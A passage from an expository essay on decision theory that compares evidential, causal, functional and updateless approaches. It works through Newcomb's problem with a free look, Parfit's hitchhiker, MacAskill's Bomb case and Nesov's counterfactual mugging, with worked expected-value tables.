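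Under EDT, she treats her choice as evidence of what he expected. One-boxing is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so she one-boxes. Under CDT, she reasons that her choice can't change what is already in the box and that two-boxing gets her $1,000 more either way, so she two-boxes. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) says that 57 years of debate have not produced a consensus about which choice is right.

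### A free look

Now suppose she can look into the opaque box before she chooses, and the predictor has accounted for how she will act after looking. Schwarz calls this case Newcomb Revelation. If she follows EDT, she takes both boxes whatever she sees. If she sees $1 million, she compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, and if she sees nothing, she compares $1,000 with $0. Her choice is no longer evidence about the contents, because she can see them.

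The predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the box empty. If she looks, she averages only $11,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 not to look. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe a version in which the experimenters will show her the contents unless she pays them $1, and she pays if she follows EDT.

Good's proof doesn't account for this loss because it uses the same probabilities for what she might see whether or not she looks. If she is convinced that she will refuse the offer and one-box, she is nearly certain that the box is full. Looking is then worth close to $1,001,000 by Good's formula, since she would see the million and take both boxes. Schwarz points out that this is clearly wrong, because the box is likely to be full only if she doesn't look.

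Her refusal is also odd because she already knows she would prefer both boxes whatever she saw. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) argues that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee this kind of reversal. If a friend with the same values and initial beliefs had more information and could only give her advice, she should surely follow it. A friend who had looked into the box would always advise her to take both, so she can predict the advice, yet under EDT she would pay to avoid acting on it.

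A woman who follows CDT, by contrast, two-boxes whether or not she looks, so looking costs her nothing. But she averages only $11,000 even if she never learns what is in the box. Looking harms the woman who follows EDT only by making her two-box, as the CDT follower does without looking. That counts against the view that knowledge itself causes the loss.

Refusing to look may seem like hiding from bad news, and the philosopher David Lewis charged that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein think a different case supports this charge better. In their example, a prisoner pays $1 to make a warning light uninformative, although none of his later decisions depends on it. The woman in Newcomb's problem pays to stop her later self from making a choice she now thinks is worse. If she could bind her later self to one-box, she would do so and take the free look.

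### What commitment and concealment are worth

If she looks, she has four policies to choose from. One is to two-box on seeing the million and one-box on seeing nothing. No predictor could correctly predict her final choice under this policy, because she would always do the opposite of what he had predicted.

Gary Drescher devised a version that avoids this problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, discuss. The predictor in this version fills the opaque box if he expects her to one-box on seeing it full. At 99% accuracy, the four policies have these values:

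| Policy | Average result |
|---|---|
| One-box whatever she sees | $990,000 |
| One-box if the opaque box is full, two-box if it is empty | $990,010 |
| Two-box whatever she sees | $11,000 |
| Two-box if the opaque box is full, one-box if it is empty | $10,010 |

If she can commit to a policy before the prediction, looking is worth $10 more on average than one-boxing without looking, because one time in a hundred the predictor wrongly leaves the opaque box empty, and she can then take the $1,000.

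She gains more if the predictor doesn't know that she will look into the box. If she follows EDT, he will probably expect her to one-box, as she would have done without looking. She can then look, take both boxes, and average 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000. As in Osborne's game, the information helps her if nobody foresees that she will have it.

### How accurate the predictor must be

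If the predictor is right with probability p, one-boxing averages p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing averages (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-boxing has the higher average if p is above 50.05%. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, derived the general threshold (1 + r)/2, where r is the smaller prize divided by the larger one.

At chance accuracy, a woman who follows EDT two-boxes and averages $501,000 whether or not she looks, so looking costs her nothing. Above the threshold, the cost rises steadily:

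| Predictor's accuracy | Cost of looking under EDT |
|---|---|
| 50.05% or less, down to chance | $0 |
| 51% | $19,000 |
| 60% | $199,000 |
| 90% | $799,000 |
| 99% | $979,000 |

She learns exactly what is in the box in every row. Only her predictability changes, and the loss grows with it.

The threshold is low enough that the predictor needn't be superhuman. Neal describes how a predictor could exceed it with present-day technology by exploiting ordinary statistical patterns, and argues that two-boxing is right in such cases. He thinks near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the chooser's thoughts. If the simulation would be conscious, the chooser can't tell whether she is real or simulated. Neal argues that CDT then also recommends one-boxing, because her choice may cause the predictor to fill the box.

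A commitment to one-box, or an updateless agent's policy of one-boxing, can get the box filled only if the prediction depends on it. A predictor can be accurate without meeting this condition. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a predictor who relies on nationality, because Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. An English woman who committed to one-boxing would still find the box empty.

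### Promises before and after the prediction

Suppose the prediction responds to commitments, and a woman who follows CDT hears about the game in advance. She wants to bind herself to one-box, because this will raise the probability of a full box from 1% to 99%, for a net expected gain of $979,000. Once the predictor has made his prediction, she refuses the same commitment, because it would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing.

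A woman who follows EDT and knows that she will see the contents still wants to sign the promise after the prediction, as long as she hasn't looked yet, because signing it would be good evidence that the box is full.

| When she can promise to one-box | Under CDT | Under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | She promises | She promises |
| After the prediction, before she looks | She refuses | She promises |
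| After she has seen the contents | She refuses | She refuses |

An updateless woman doesn't need the promise. Even if she sees the million, she leaves the $1,000 behind because she follows the policy that was best by her earlier probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same answer with functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent asks what would happen if her decision procedure produced a different choice, and assumes that an accurate prediction of that choice would have been different too.

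They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act in advance, it is also rational to act predictably as if one had done so. Acting this way avoids the expense of contracts and the need to foresee every situation. They also object that CDT tells its followers to switch, if they could, to another theory for future predictions while still using CDT for predictions already made. Some causal decision theorists accept this and say that rational choice can be inconsistent over time.

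EDT may need a similar addition. The essay *Can you control the past?* (2021) suggests that attractive versions of EDT require an agent to follow the policy it would have wanted to commit to before learning what it now knows.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a problem with the same structure. A woman is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive. He can't enforce the payment, but in Yudkowsky and Soares's version he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1 million.

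Once she is safe, she gains nothing by paying, so she would refuse under both CDT and EDT. She can foresee this in the desert, so she can't honestly promise to pay. The driver will leave her behind 99% of the time, so her expected loss is $990,000. If she were someone who would pay, he would leave her behind only 1% of the time, and her expected loss would be 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.

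She changes her mind about paying when she learns that she has reached the city. She could hardly avoid learning this, so ignorance is not a practical remedy, but an enforceable contract would save her life. If she were updateless, she would pay even without a contract.

Many people think that the hitchhiker should pay the driver but that someone who sees two full boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is inconsistent, because in both problems a person receives something worth $1 million only if someone predicts that they will then give up $1,000. They suggest that people may react differently because the thought of dying in the desert is vivid, or because refusing to pay feels like betraying a rescuer.

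### Whether the poor chooser is irrational

One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Lewis replied for the two-boxers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He argued that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was none to be had by the time they chose. He called the one-boxers "pre-rewarded" to avoid suggesting that their choice had caused the reward.

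Lewis admitted that this reply would not persuade a one-boxer. He tried to construct a parallel problem in which the predictor would announce a reward for choices that are irrational by EDT's standard. Such a problem is impossible because if the announcement makes a choice strong evidence of a million, EDT counts that choice as rational. One-boxers can therefore consistently deny that rational people can expect to end up poorer in this way. Lewis called the dispute a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* (2018) also concludes that the argument from riches doesn't settle it.

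The free look makes the taunt awkward for defenders of EDT, because people who follow EDT take both boxes once they have looked. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who one-boxes when the box is opaque, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Chloe reminds Erica of a game with transparent boxes in which a man named Fred saw a million and left the $1,000 behind. Fred ended up richer than both of them, but Erica agrees that he chose wrongly. She says she can't fairly compare herself with him, because he saw a full box and she saw an empty one.

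Chloe thinks comparing her winnings with Erica's is unfair for a similar reason, since Erica had more money in front of her. If two people face boxes with the same contents, the one who takes both always leaves with $1,000 more. The two women agree about what everyone won but disagree about whom to compare.

*Decision and Foreknowledge* (Gallow 2021) explains why one-boxing can seem to achieve more than it does. In its example, a person chooses between two boxes that contain the same amount. Each holds $100 if a reliable predictor expected her to take the left box, and $10 if the predictor expected her to take the right one. EDT recommends the left box. But a friend who has seen inside both boxes knows that the person will get the same amount from either. Leaning towards the left box makes her more confident that it contains $100, without changing what it contains.

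This is a good argument about what to do after the prediction. It doesn't show that her disposition to take the left box is useless, because before the prediction the same friend might well tell her to become someone who takes the left box.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to Lewis's position by distinguishing two kinds of predictor. The first rewards people for following a silly rule, such as always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet, and their success does not show that the rule is rational. The second, Newcomb's predictor, responds only to what he expects people to do, whatever reasoning leads them to do it. Anyone can get the million by predictably one-boxing, so Yudkowsky and Soares deny that he rewards irrationality. They also think it would be strange if people wanted to keep the correct theory of rationality from their own children.

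MacAskill answers that a theory can judge acts and dispositions separately. Under CDT, two-boxing can be the right act even though one-boxing is the right disposition to have. This fits well with the view that the loss comes from a lack of commitment power. The woman who two-boxes may have made no mistake when she chose. She is poor because she couldn't give herself a more profitable disposition before the prediction, or didn't know that she should.

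### A bomb in the box

An updateless policy can require a painful choice when the predictor is wrong. Suppose he fills the opaque box if he expects the woman to take only that box on seeing it empty. Her best policy is then to take only the opaque box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. This policy earns her an average of $990,990, but one time in a hundred the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty, and she gets nothing because she has to leave the visible $1,000.

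In MacAskill's Bomb case, the last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. She can see a live bomb in Left, which will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left because he expected her to take Right, and he would have put no bomb there if he had expected her to take Left. His predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases.

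According to CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100, but according to FDT, she should take Left and burn. Judged beforehand, the policy of taking Right costs her $100, while the policy of taking Left even if she sees a bomb harms her only if the predictor makes a mistake. Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad for her as losing $100.

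MacAskill argues that no theory should recommend this. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that a person who is certain what each act will bring should choose the one with the highest utility. Someone who accepts this principle must also say that taking both boxes is right when both are visibly full, and that the rescued hitchhiker acts rationally if she doesn't pay.

Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes a similar objection with an example about blackmail. A man can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and he will never face blackmail again. FDT tells him to refuse, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls this recommendation insane, because the man is already being blackmailed and can no longer prevent it. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

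He also denies that FDT's followers simply do better. Among people who are already facing blackmail, those who pay do better than those who refuse. Those who would refuse do better only if the comparison includes the blackmail they avoid. A person could also get that protection under CDT. If she were proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, refusing would be rational for her, and a blackmailer who knew this would leave her alone.

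The AI researcher Abram Demski defends the updateless answer in a reply to MacAskill. He argues that a decision problem should include an account of how people come to face it. In Bomb, the predictor's error rate provides this account, and it is so low that almost nobody who would take Left ever sees a bomb. Demski therefore judges the policy ex ante, by the probabilities that held before anyone saw the boxes. By that standard, taking Left is a good policy, though it very rarely leads to burning.

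MacAskill objects that earlier probabilities can be a poor guide. Suppose a woman expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but tastes both and prefers hummus. She should obviously choose hummus. Demski replies that an updateless agent would also choose hummus, because her best policy beforehand is to choose whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer. An updateless agent departs from ordinary updating only where, as in Bomb, what she would do after seeing something affects how likely she is to see it.

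Bomb also depends on what the predictor foresaw. In MacAskill's version, the predictor runs a simulation of the woman, and a commenter on the essay asks what the simulated woman sees. If she sees no bomb, she takes Left, and the predictor should leave that box empty. A real woman who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor has made a mistake. She can take Right without changing what the simulated woman would have done, so her best policy lets her live. The conflict arises only if the predictor foresaw what she would do on seeing a bomb.

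The essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) offers a compromise for that version. It describes taking Left as keeping a commitment to one's past self, without claiming that the choice is rational at the time. The woman should have resolved long ago to do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do. A strong enough resolution would make her take Left, though whether anyone could keep it with a bomb in view is a psychological question.

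If she had used a machine before the prediction to bind herself to take Left, even a follower of CDT could agree that this was a good gamble and that she was extraordinarily unlucky. Without the machine, taking Left means choosing to burn when she could pay $100 and live. MacAskill and Schwarz therefore don't dispute the value of commitment here, but they deny that wishing she had committed gives her a reason to act as if she had.

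## A payment demanded after the coin has landed

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a woman who leaves the $1,000 behind usually gets $1 million, and the hitchhiker who pays her driver has survived. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), by contrast, describes a payment that brings the payer nothing.

An honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks a woman for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails. She will never meet him again, and nothing else depends on her answer. Nesov also assumes that the coin lands tails in practically every version of events, so she can't take comfort in the idea from quantum physics that another version of her saw heads and collected the money.

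If the predictor is always right, then before the coin is tossed, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 and refusing is worth $0. If he is right with probability p whatever her policy is, paying is worth $5,000 × p − $50 and refusing is worth $5,000 × (1 − p), so paying is the better policy as long as p is above 50.5%.

### What the news costs her

A woman who updates knows the coin landed tails. Paying would cost her $100 and gain her nothing, so she refuses under both CDT and EDT. A good predictor would have foreseen her refusal and given her nothing on heads. But according to LessWrong, she would have seen the value of agreeing if he had asked her before the toss.

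A small change to the problem shows how learning the result leaves her worse off. Suppose he asks for her answer after the toss but before he reveals the result, and acts on that answer. She says yes. If she openly looks at the coin first, he learns nothing from a yes on heads, because he knows she would have said no on tails.

| Situation | On heads | On tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| She answers without knowing the result | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
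| She looks first, and he knows it | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| She looks first, and he doesn't know it | $10,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| She looks first, but has signed a contract to pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |

Looking openly costs her $4,950, while looking secretly gains her $50. Looking does no harm if she has already signed a suitable contract and the predictor knows about it. Nesov suggests one in which she forfeits $1,000 to a third party if the coin lands tails and she refuses to pay the $100. Any forfeit above $100 would work, and she never has to hand it over, because paying is cheaper than refusing. So far, her lack of commitment power explains the whole loss.

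### Hiding a low card

An ordinary person can play the predictor's part. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a card game that they consider equivalent to Nesov's problem. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars, so she wants him to think it is low. Bob faces his own penalties, which he minimizes by stating what he believes.

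Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. If she hides it and he says 1/2, she loses 25 cents. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob will conclude that any card she hides is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high one. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, compared with 25 cents if she never shows a card.

If Alice can't commit, she does better not to look at her card, as long as Bob knows she hasn't looked. She then hides it and loses 25 cents instead of an average of 50. If she could visibly commit to hiding every card, she could look safely. An updateless Alice hides the low card without having committed to anything. She loses 25 cents that she could have saved by turning the card over, because the same policy would have reduced her loss if she had drawn a high card. This works even if Bob is in the next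 room and can't see her face, as long as he is good at working out how she thinks.

### When she hears of the offer too late

The woman in Nesov's problem first hears of the predictor when he asks for the money, so unlike the viewer of the unmarked clock, she never had a chance to use a commitment device, such as a contract. Once he has asked, signing a contract that made her pay would only lose her $100. If she is updateless, she still pays, because paying is the better policy by the probabilities she would have given heads and tails before she knew the result.

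Paying is the better policy even if she would have thought such an offer wildly unlikely. If she would have given it one chance in a billion, the policy of paying was worth a billionth of $4,950, while refusing was worth nothing. A second predictor could change the answer, though. A commenter on Nesov's essay imagines one who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first. Suppose she had been certain that she would meet exactly one of the two. Refusing is then the better policy if she would have given the second more than about a 33% chance. Having met the first doesn't change this, because an updateless chooser goes on using her earlier probabilities.

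She therefore needs earlier probabilities that cover the case, even if she never thought about it. Demski and Garrabrant regard this as a serious difficulty for updateless decision theory, because the theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. A real agent keeps thinking of new possibilities, so its earlier self didn't know enough to make all of its decisions.

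### A promise that nobody had to sign

One view is that updatelessness is just a very good substitute for commitment devices. Demski and Garrabrant describe it as doing "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do". On this reading, it works like a free contract that covers everything and is always in place in time. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) similarly observes that an agent who acts as it would ideally have committed to act gets the same results without any chance to commit. It adds that updatelessness makes no difference in a game where each player makes one choice that doesn't depend on anything they observe. If the woman had made her only choice before the toss, she would have chosen the same way whether she was an updating agent or an updateless one.

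Martín Soto proposes a test that fits this view. He calls a decision theory dynamically stable if it always acts as it would if it could commit to policies. A stable agent never gains from being able to commit. CDT and EDT fail the test because a woman who follows either theory pays the predictor if she was able to sign a contract in time and refuses if she wasn't. The contract is worth up to $4,950 to her, but nothing to an updateless woman whose policy the predictor can already foresee, since the updateless woman pays with or without it.

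In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied's compromise for the Bomb case relies on a resolution to do whatever one would have wanted to bind oneself to do. He calls this the "great commitment" and thinks people can make it in their heads, much as someone who resolves at night to get up early may then do so. In his terms, decision theory studies which choices are rational, and commitment theory studies how people should make their future selves irrational.

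This weakens the claim that Nesov's woman had no device. If she made the great commitment years ago, it covers even a predictor she had never heard of, and she pays because she resolved to. If she never made it, then under Schmied's approach she has no promise to keep, and no reason to make one now, because she knows it would cost her $100. An updateless woman pays whether or not she made the commitment. The two approaches therefore recommend the same acts only to people who have already made it.

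Schmied offers this framing to people who find updateless advice absurd, but he thinks it ultimately fails because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions it is meant to sidestep.

### Binding oneself at one o'clock

Under CDT, a commitment's starting time limits what it can do. Suppose an agent follows CDT and can rewrite its own code. A predictor scans it at noon. At 1 p.m. the agent learns that it will face Newcomb's problem twice that afternoon. The predictor will fill one pair of boxes using the noon scan and the other using a new scan at 2 p.m.

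CDT favours a commitment made before a prediction but not one made after it, so the agent rewrites itself at 1 p.m. to one-box in the second game and stays a two-boxer in the first. If his predictions are 99% accurate in both games, the average results are:

| Agent | Game based on the noon scan | Game based on the 2 p.m. scan |
|---|---|---|
| Follows CDT, and rewrites itself at 1 p.m. | $11,000 | $990,000 |
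| Updateless | $990,000 | $990,000 |

Arbital's *Son of CDT* names the rewritten agent after its parent. It notes that if this agent creates others, they will all treat the time of the first rewrite as special and ignore any prediction based on an earlier scan.

The same thing happens in Nesov's problem if the predictor uses the noon scan and tosses the coin at 2 p.m. Suppose that at 1 p.m. the agent has heard of the offer and can sign a contract to pay $100 if the coin lands tails. Under CDT the agent refuses, because the contract has an even chance of costing it $100 and can't affect the prediction. So for a follower of CDT, a chance to commit before the toss may still come too late. A follower of EDT would sign at 1 p.m., because signing is good evidence about what the scan showed, but would refuse to sign once it knew that the coin had landed tails.

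*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives a version with blackmail. A rogue researcher has stolen a copy of an agent's original code and is deciding whether to release a virus that would let him extort money from it. The agent can still rewrite itself so that it would never pay. If the researcher could tell from the stolen code that the agent would rewrite itself this way, he would not release the virus. But a CDT agent sees no benefit in rewriting itself, because its actions can no longer affect the copy, so it leaves its code unchanged and ends up paying.

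*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) gives an extreme case of this, in which a predictor decides what to put in the box before the chooser is born. Someone who follows CDT will then never have a reason to bind herself to one-box, however early she gets the chance.

Updatelessness therefore covers cases that no commitment made under CDT would cover. The difference may be small for humans. Schmied argues that nobody has ever predicted people in enough detail to tell someone who will make the great commitment from someone who has been updateless all along. The difference matters more for a program whose code can leak.

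The two kinds of agent also pay for different reasons. A woman who has signed Nesov's contract pays to avoid losing $1,000 and may well wish she had never signed, whereas an updateless woman has nothing to regret. Yudkowsky describes an updateless mind as learning by responding to news as its earlier self would have wanted it to in that situation. Such a mind denies that rational choice ever meant choosing the best act for the situation one turns out to be in. If he is right, paying is rational even without the contract, which only protects people who would otherwise make the mistake of refusing.

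### Why she might keep the money

Others think updatelessness offers less than a commitment device does. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni builds on Hedden's view that rationality depends on how a person chooses at each moment. He treats a person's earlier and later selves as two decision-makers who mostly share values but have different evidence. If the earlier self can bind the later one, she should, and this needs no special theory to explain it. If she can't, the later self should do what is best by her own evidence. The earlier self's intention that the later self will pay doesn't bind the later self, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

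In Nesov's problem, this means that the woman can wish she had signed a contract and still be right to keep her $100. DiGiovanni would blame any loss on her earlier self's inability to bind her. He makes a similar point about Parfit's hitchhiker. Suppose the hitchhiker's mother, who wants her to survive as much as she does herself, finds her safe in the city with the driver, who is frail and harmless. If the driver demanded that the mother burn $5, hardly anyone would expect her to do it. DiGiovanni thinks the hitchhiker is in the same position, since she too faces a demand after the rescue is over.

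The case for refusing to pay is stronger than the case for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Someone who acts as if she had promised to one-box usually finds that the predictor believed in that promise and filled the box, whereas acting as if she had promised to pay Nesov's predictor just loses her $100. The case for refusing is stronger still when the stakes are higher, as in a variant where she must let the predictor cut off her hand, and he would have saved her life if the coin had landed heads. A policy of agreeing may still be a good one before the toss, but far fewer people would keep to it.

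Defenders of paying often say that people who pay do better on average. Critics answer that this average includes the result on heads, which the person asked to pay knows didn't happen. She would need a separate reason to give that result any weight.

Demski replies that people do decision theory to guide choices they haven't yet faced. Anyone who considers the problem now doesn't know how a future coin will land, and can see that paying is the best policy. If she later decides to keep the money, she will be using principles that she now thinks are mistaken. This is a good reason to become someone who pays in the future, but a weaker reason to pay for a woman who has never thought about such offers and now faces one. Demski himself says that an agent that refuses a few such demands before settling on paying hasn't clearly been irrational, though it shouldn't keep refusing forever.

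Another argument changes the game so that refusing is worse however the coin lands. The predictor now asks a woman for $100 on either result, and gives her $10,000 if she would have paid on the other one. If she would pay on both results, she gains $9,900 whichever one occurs, and if she would refuse on both, she gets nothing. This comparison doesn't use an average, so nobody can object that it counts money from a result that didn't occur.

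A woman who updates on the coin's result might also pay in this game, if she expects to make the same choice after either result and so treats paying now as evidence that she would have paid after the other. The predictor could make that inference less automatic by asking for $200 on tails. Payers would then gain $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails. Under CDT she still refuses, because paying can't change what she would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

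The example shows that refusing to pay can lose money however the coin lands, but it doesn't settle whether refusing is irrational. The heads self and the tails self are like the two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A contract would get her the $9,900, so someone who attributes the loss to a lack of commitment power can accept every number in the example.

### Whether she still cares about heads

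The smoker who became less patient overnight had no reason to follow her old policy, because it no longer served what she wanted. Something similar may happen to Nesov's woman. Before the toss, she wants money both if the coin lands heads and if it lands tails. If after the toss she wants only money for herself in the outcome that occurred, then learning the result changes what she wants as well as what she believes.

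Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory, takes this possibility seriously. He says that human values seem to depend on who and where a person is, and that his theory assumed such values away, which may explain why its advice looks bizarre to many people. He considers an agent who still cares about outcomes she is no longer in, but only a little. Suppose the predictor offered $101 on heads instead of $10,000. Before the flip, being someone who pays would have an expected value of 50 cents, so a fully updateless agent would pay. An agent who gave money on heads even 2% less weight than money on tails would refuse. In the original problem, she would pay as long as she gave money on heads more than 1% of the weight she gave money on tails.

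The dispute about whether to pay is therefore partly about what she values. If she still wants things to go well on both heads and tails, paying the $100 is part of a plan she still endorses. If she doesn't, paying is a sacrifice for her earlier self, and she would need a resolute chooser's loyalty to make it.

A commenter on Nesov's essay offers a more everyday example. A lottery company comes to a man's house with its last two tickets, one of which wins $10,000. He is out, so his best friend buys him one for $100, and it loses. The friend then asks for his money back. Most people would pay him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when the friend bought it. But other commenters point out that the man also wants to protect the friendship and have his friend do him such favours again. Nothing suggests that the friend would have withheld a winning ticket from a man who wouldn't have repaid him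 for a losing one. So the example shows that people honour bargains they would have made, but not that they would do so for a stranger they will never see again.

An updating woman might also pay if she suspects that she is a simulation. Suppose that on heads the predictor predicts her choice by simulating someone just like her hearing that the coin landed tails. She can't tell whether she is the real woman on tails or the simulated one on heads. If she thinks these equally likely and cares how much the real woman gets, the expected value of paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 by her current probabilities, so she pays even under CDT. This reason to pay has nothing to do with updatelessness, and it disappears if the predictor doesn't use such a simulation.

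### Whether to blame the rule or the missing device

Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended a similar division of blame in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), which Meacham discusses. In one case, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the first is worth 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from Eden, a loss of 10 on the same scale.

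Eve is better off taking each piece, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She can foresee this, and she learns nothing along the way that would change her mind. If she could bind herself to stop after 100 pieces, she would get almost 1. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that being able to bind oneself is extremely useful, but that people who can't are no less rational, even though some situations leave them worse off.

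Meacham turns their conclusion into what he calls the Binding Principle, which says that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for people who can't bind themselves. Under this principle, losses like the one from looking into the box wouldn't count against EDT, and neither would its result in a betting example from Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it.

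If she follows EDT, she backs the Red Sox whether she hears that she will win or lose, because a winning bet on them pays more than one on the Yankees and a losing bet costs less. She therefore loses an average of $7 over the ten games. Without the predictor, or with a binding promise to back the Yankees, she would gain an average of $7. If she follows CDT, she backs the Yankees whatever the predictor tells her.

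Meacham rejects the Binding Principle. He says that a choice with a binding option is a different problem, so what someone would do in it can't excuse a bad result in the original. People would have a good excuse if no decision theory could avoid the loss without binding. But some can, and he constructs one called cohesive decision theory. It tells a person to follow the strategy that scores highest by her initial probabilities and utilities, where a strategy S assigns an act to every decision problem she might face. In the evidential version, the score adds up the values of all the possible worlds w:

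Value of S = Σ Pr₀(w given S) × U₀(w)

The subscripts mark her initial probabilities and utilities. Because this formula also uses her initial utilities, it implies that the smoker should abstain. Meacham's second version uses her current utilities and averages over what she now thinks her initial probabilities might have been. That version is closer to updatelessness as defined here, since it changes only which probabilities she uses.

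Meacham stresses that the theory doesn't require willpower, plans, foresight or any earlier commitment. Like CDT and EDT, it is a rule for choosing an act, whereas resolute choice needs a plan to carry out. Some people ask why anyone should act on her initial probabilities instead of her current ones. Meacham replies that people who ask this often assume that reason requires maximizing expected utility by current probabilities, which is the point in dispute. He thinks we should judge a theory by whether its advice is intuitively correct.

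This standard doesn't clearly favour paying Nesov's predictor, since many people's intuition is to keep the money. The answer also depends on which probabilities count as initial. Using the first ones a person ever had seems arbitrary to Meacham, so he prefers those she ought to have had with no evidence. Someone with those probabilities would almost certainly not know that the coin would land tails, but it is much less obvious how likely she would think it that a predictor rewards refusal.

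Cohesive decision theory also lacks a contract's power to make someone follow through. Meacham describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to give in and drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under cohesive decision theory she should go and then not drink, even though she will probably get drunk. A sophisticated chooser would stay home unless a friend could reliably keep her from drinking. Someone who doubts that she will follow the theory at the bar therefore still has a use for such a friend.

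### Whether a chooser would keep her own rule

The decision theorist Sylvester Kollin argues that a sophisticated chooser who follows CDT or EDT is dynamically consistent in Nesov's problem, on the usual definition. She foresees that she will refuse to pay, so she never plans to pay, and she carries out the plan she does make. Kollin disputes the common view that CDT and EDT are dynamically inconsistent here because their followers want to commit to paying and then refuse.

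Soto answered that by stability he meant not needing commitments. Kollin thought this made the criticism somewhat question-begging, and asked whether needing commitments is a defect in a theory. Sophisticated choice fails Soto's test, but someone who thinks contracts are useful tools for rational people, as Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne do, won't see that as a defect.

Dai tried to state the problem without the word "commitment" by asking whether an agent who could adopt any decision theory would keep the one it has. A sophisticated chooser would not, because before it knew how the coin had landed, it could raise its expected winnings from $0 to $4,950 by turning itself into an agent that pays. Kollin noted that philosophers call a theory self-recommending if it permits its own adoption. He thought whether sophisticated choice is self-recommending might depend on how one interprets it, but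 agreed that it may undermine itself.

Meacham had already applied this standard to CDT and EDT. He considers only people who expect to update correctly, keep the same values and follow their theory, since anyone who doubted this would have other reasons to want a different rule. Even so, EDT fails in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and CDT fails in Satan's apple. Both theories pass if these people can bind themselves, because each permits the binding act that gets the best result. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents who maximize expected utility keep their own properties over time, and sketch basic results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

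Yudkowsky and Soares, who criticize CDT on these grounds, use "rational" only for decision procedures that the best theory of choice would endorse. DiGiovanni can grant that believing in updatelessness might be useful beforehand and still deny that this makes the later payment rational. He worries that people will rely on the belief where that justification fails, such as when they never had an earlier self who would have wanted to bind them.

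The answer to Dai's question depends on when the agent considers it. Before the toss, an updating agent would switch to a rule that pays. If it first considers the question after hearing that the coin landed tails, it would rather keep a rule that refuses, at least for this one demand. An updateless agent would keep its rule at both times, but after the toss it would do so because it still uses its earlier probabilities, which its critics say it has no reason to do.

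## The same demand when the coin is a digit of pi

A woman who pays Nesov's predictor after the coin lands tails can at least say that it might have landed heads. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov removes that possibility by replacing the coin with a digit of pi. The predictor asks for $100 if the 10,000th decimal digit is even, and gives $10,000 if it is odd to anyone who would have paid in the even case. The digit is 8, so the predictor asks for the $100.

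Before she knows the digit, she thinks it equally likely to be odd or even, so the policy of paying is worth $4,950 to her, as it was with the coin. Once she has calculated the digit, she knows it was 8 all along and she could never have won the $10,000. Philosophers call her earlier state logical uncertainty, because she could have ended it by reasoning alone.

Openly doing the calculation before she answers the predictor costs her $4,950 by her earlier odds, just as openly looking at the coin did.

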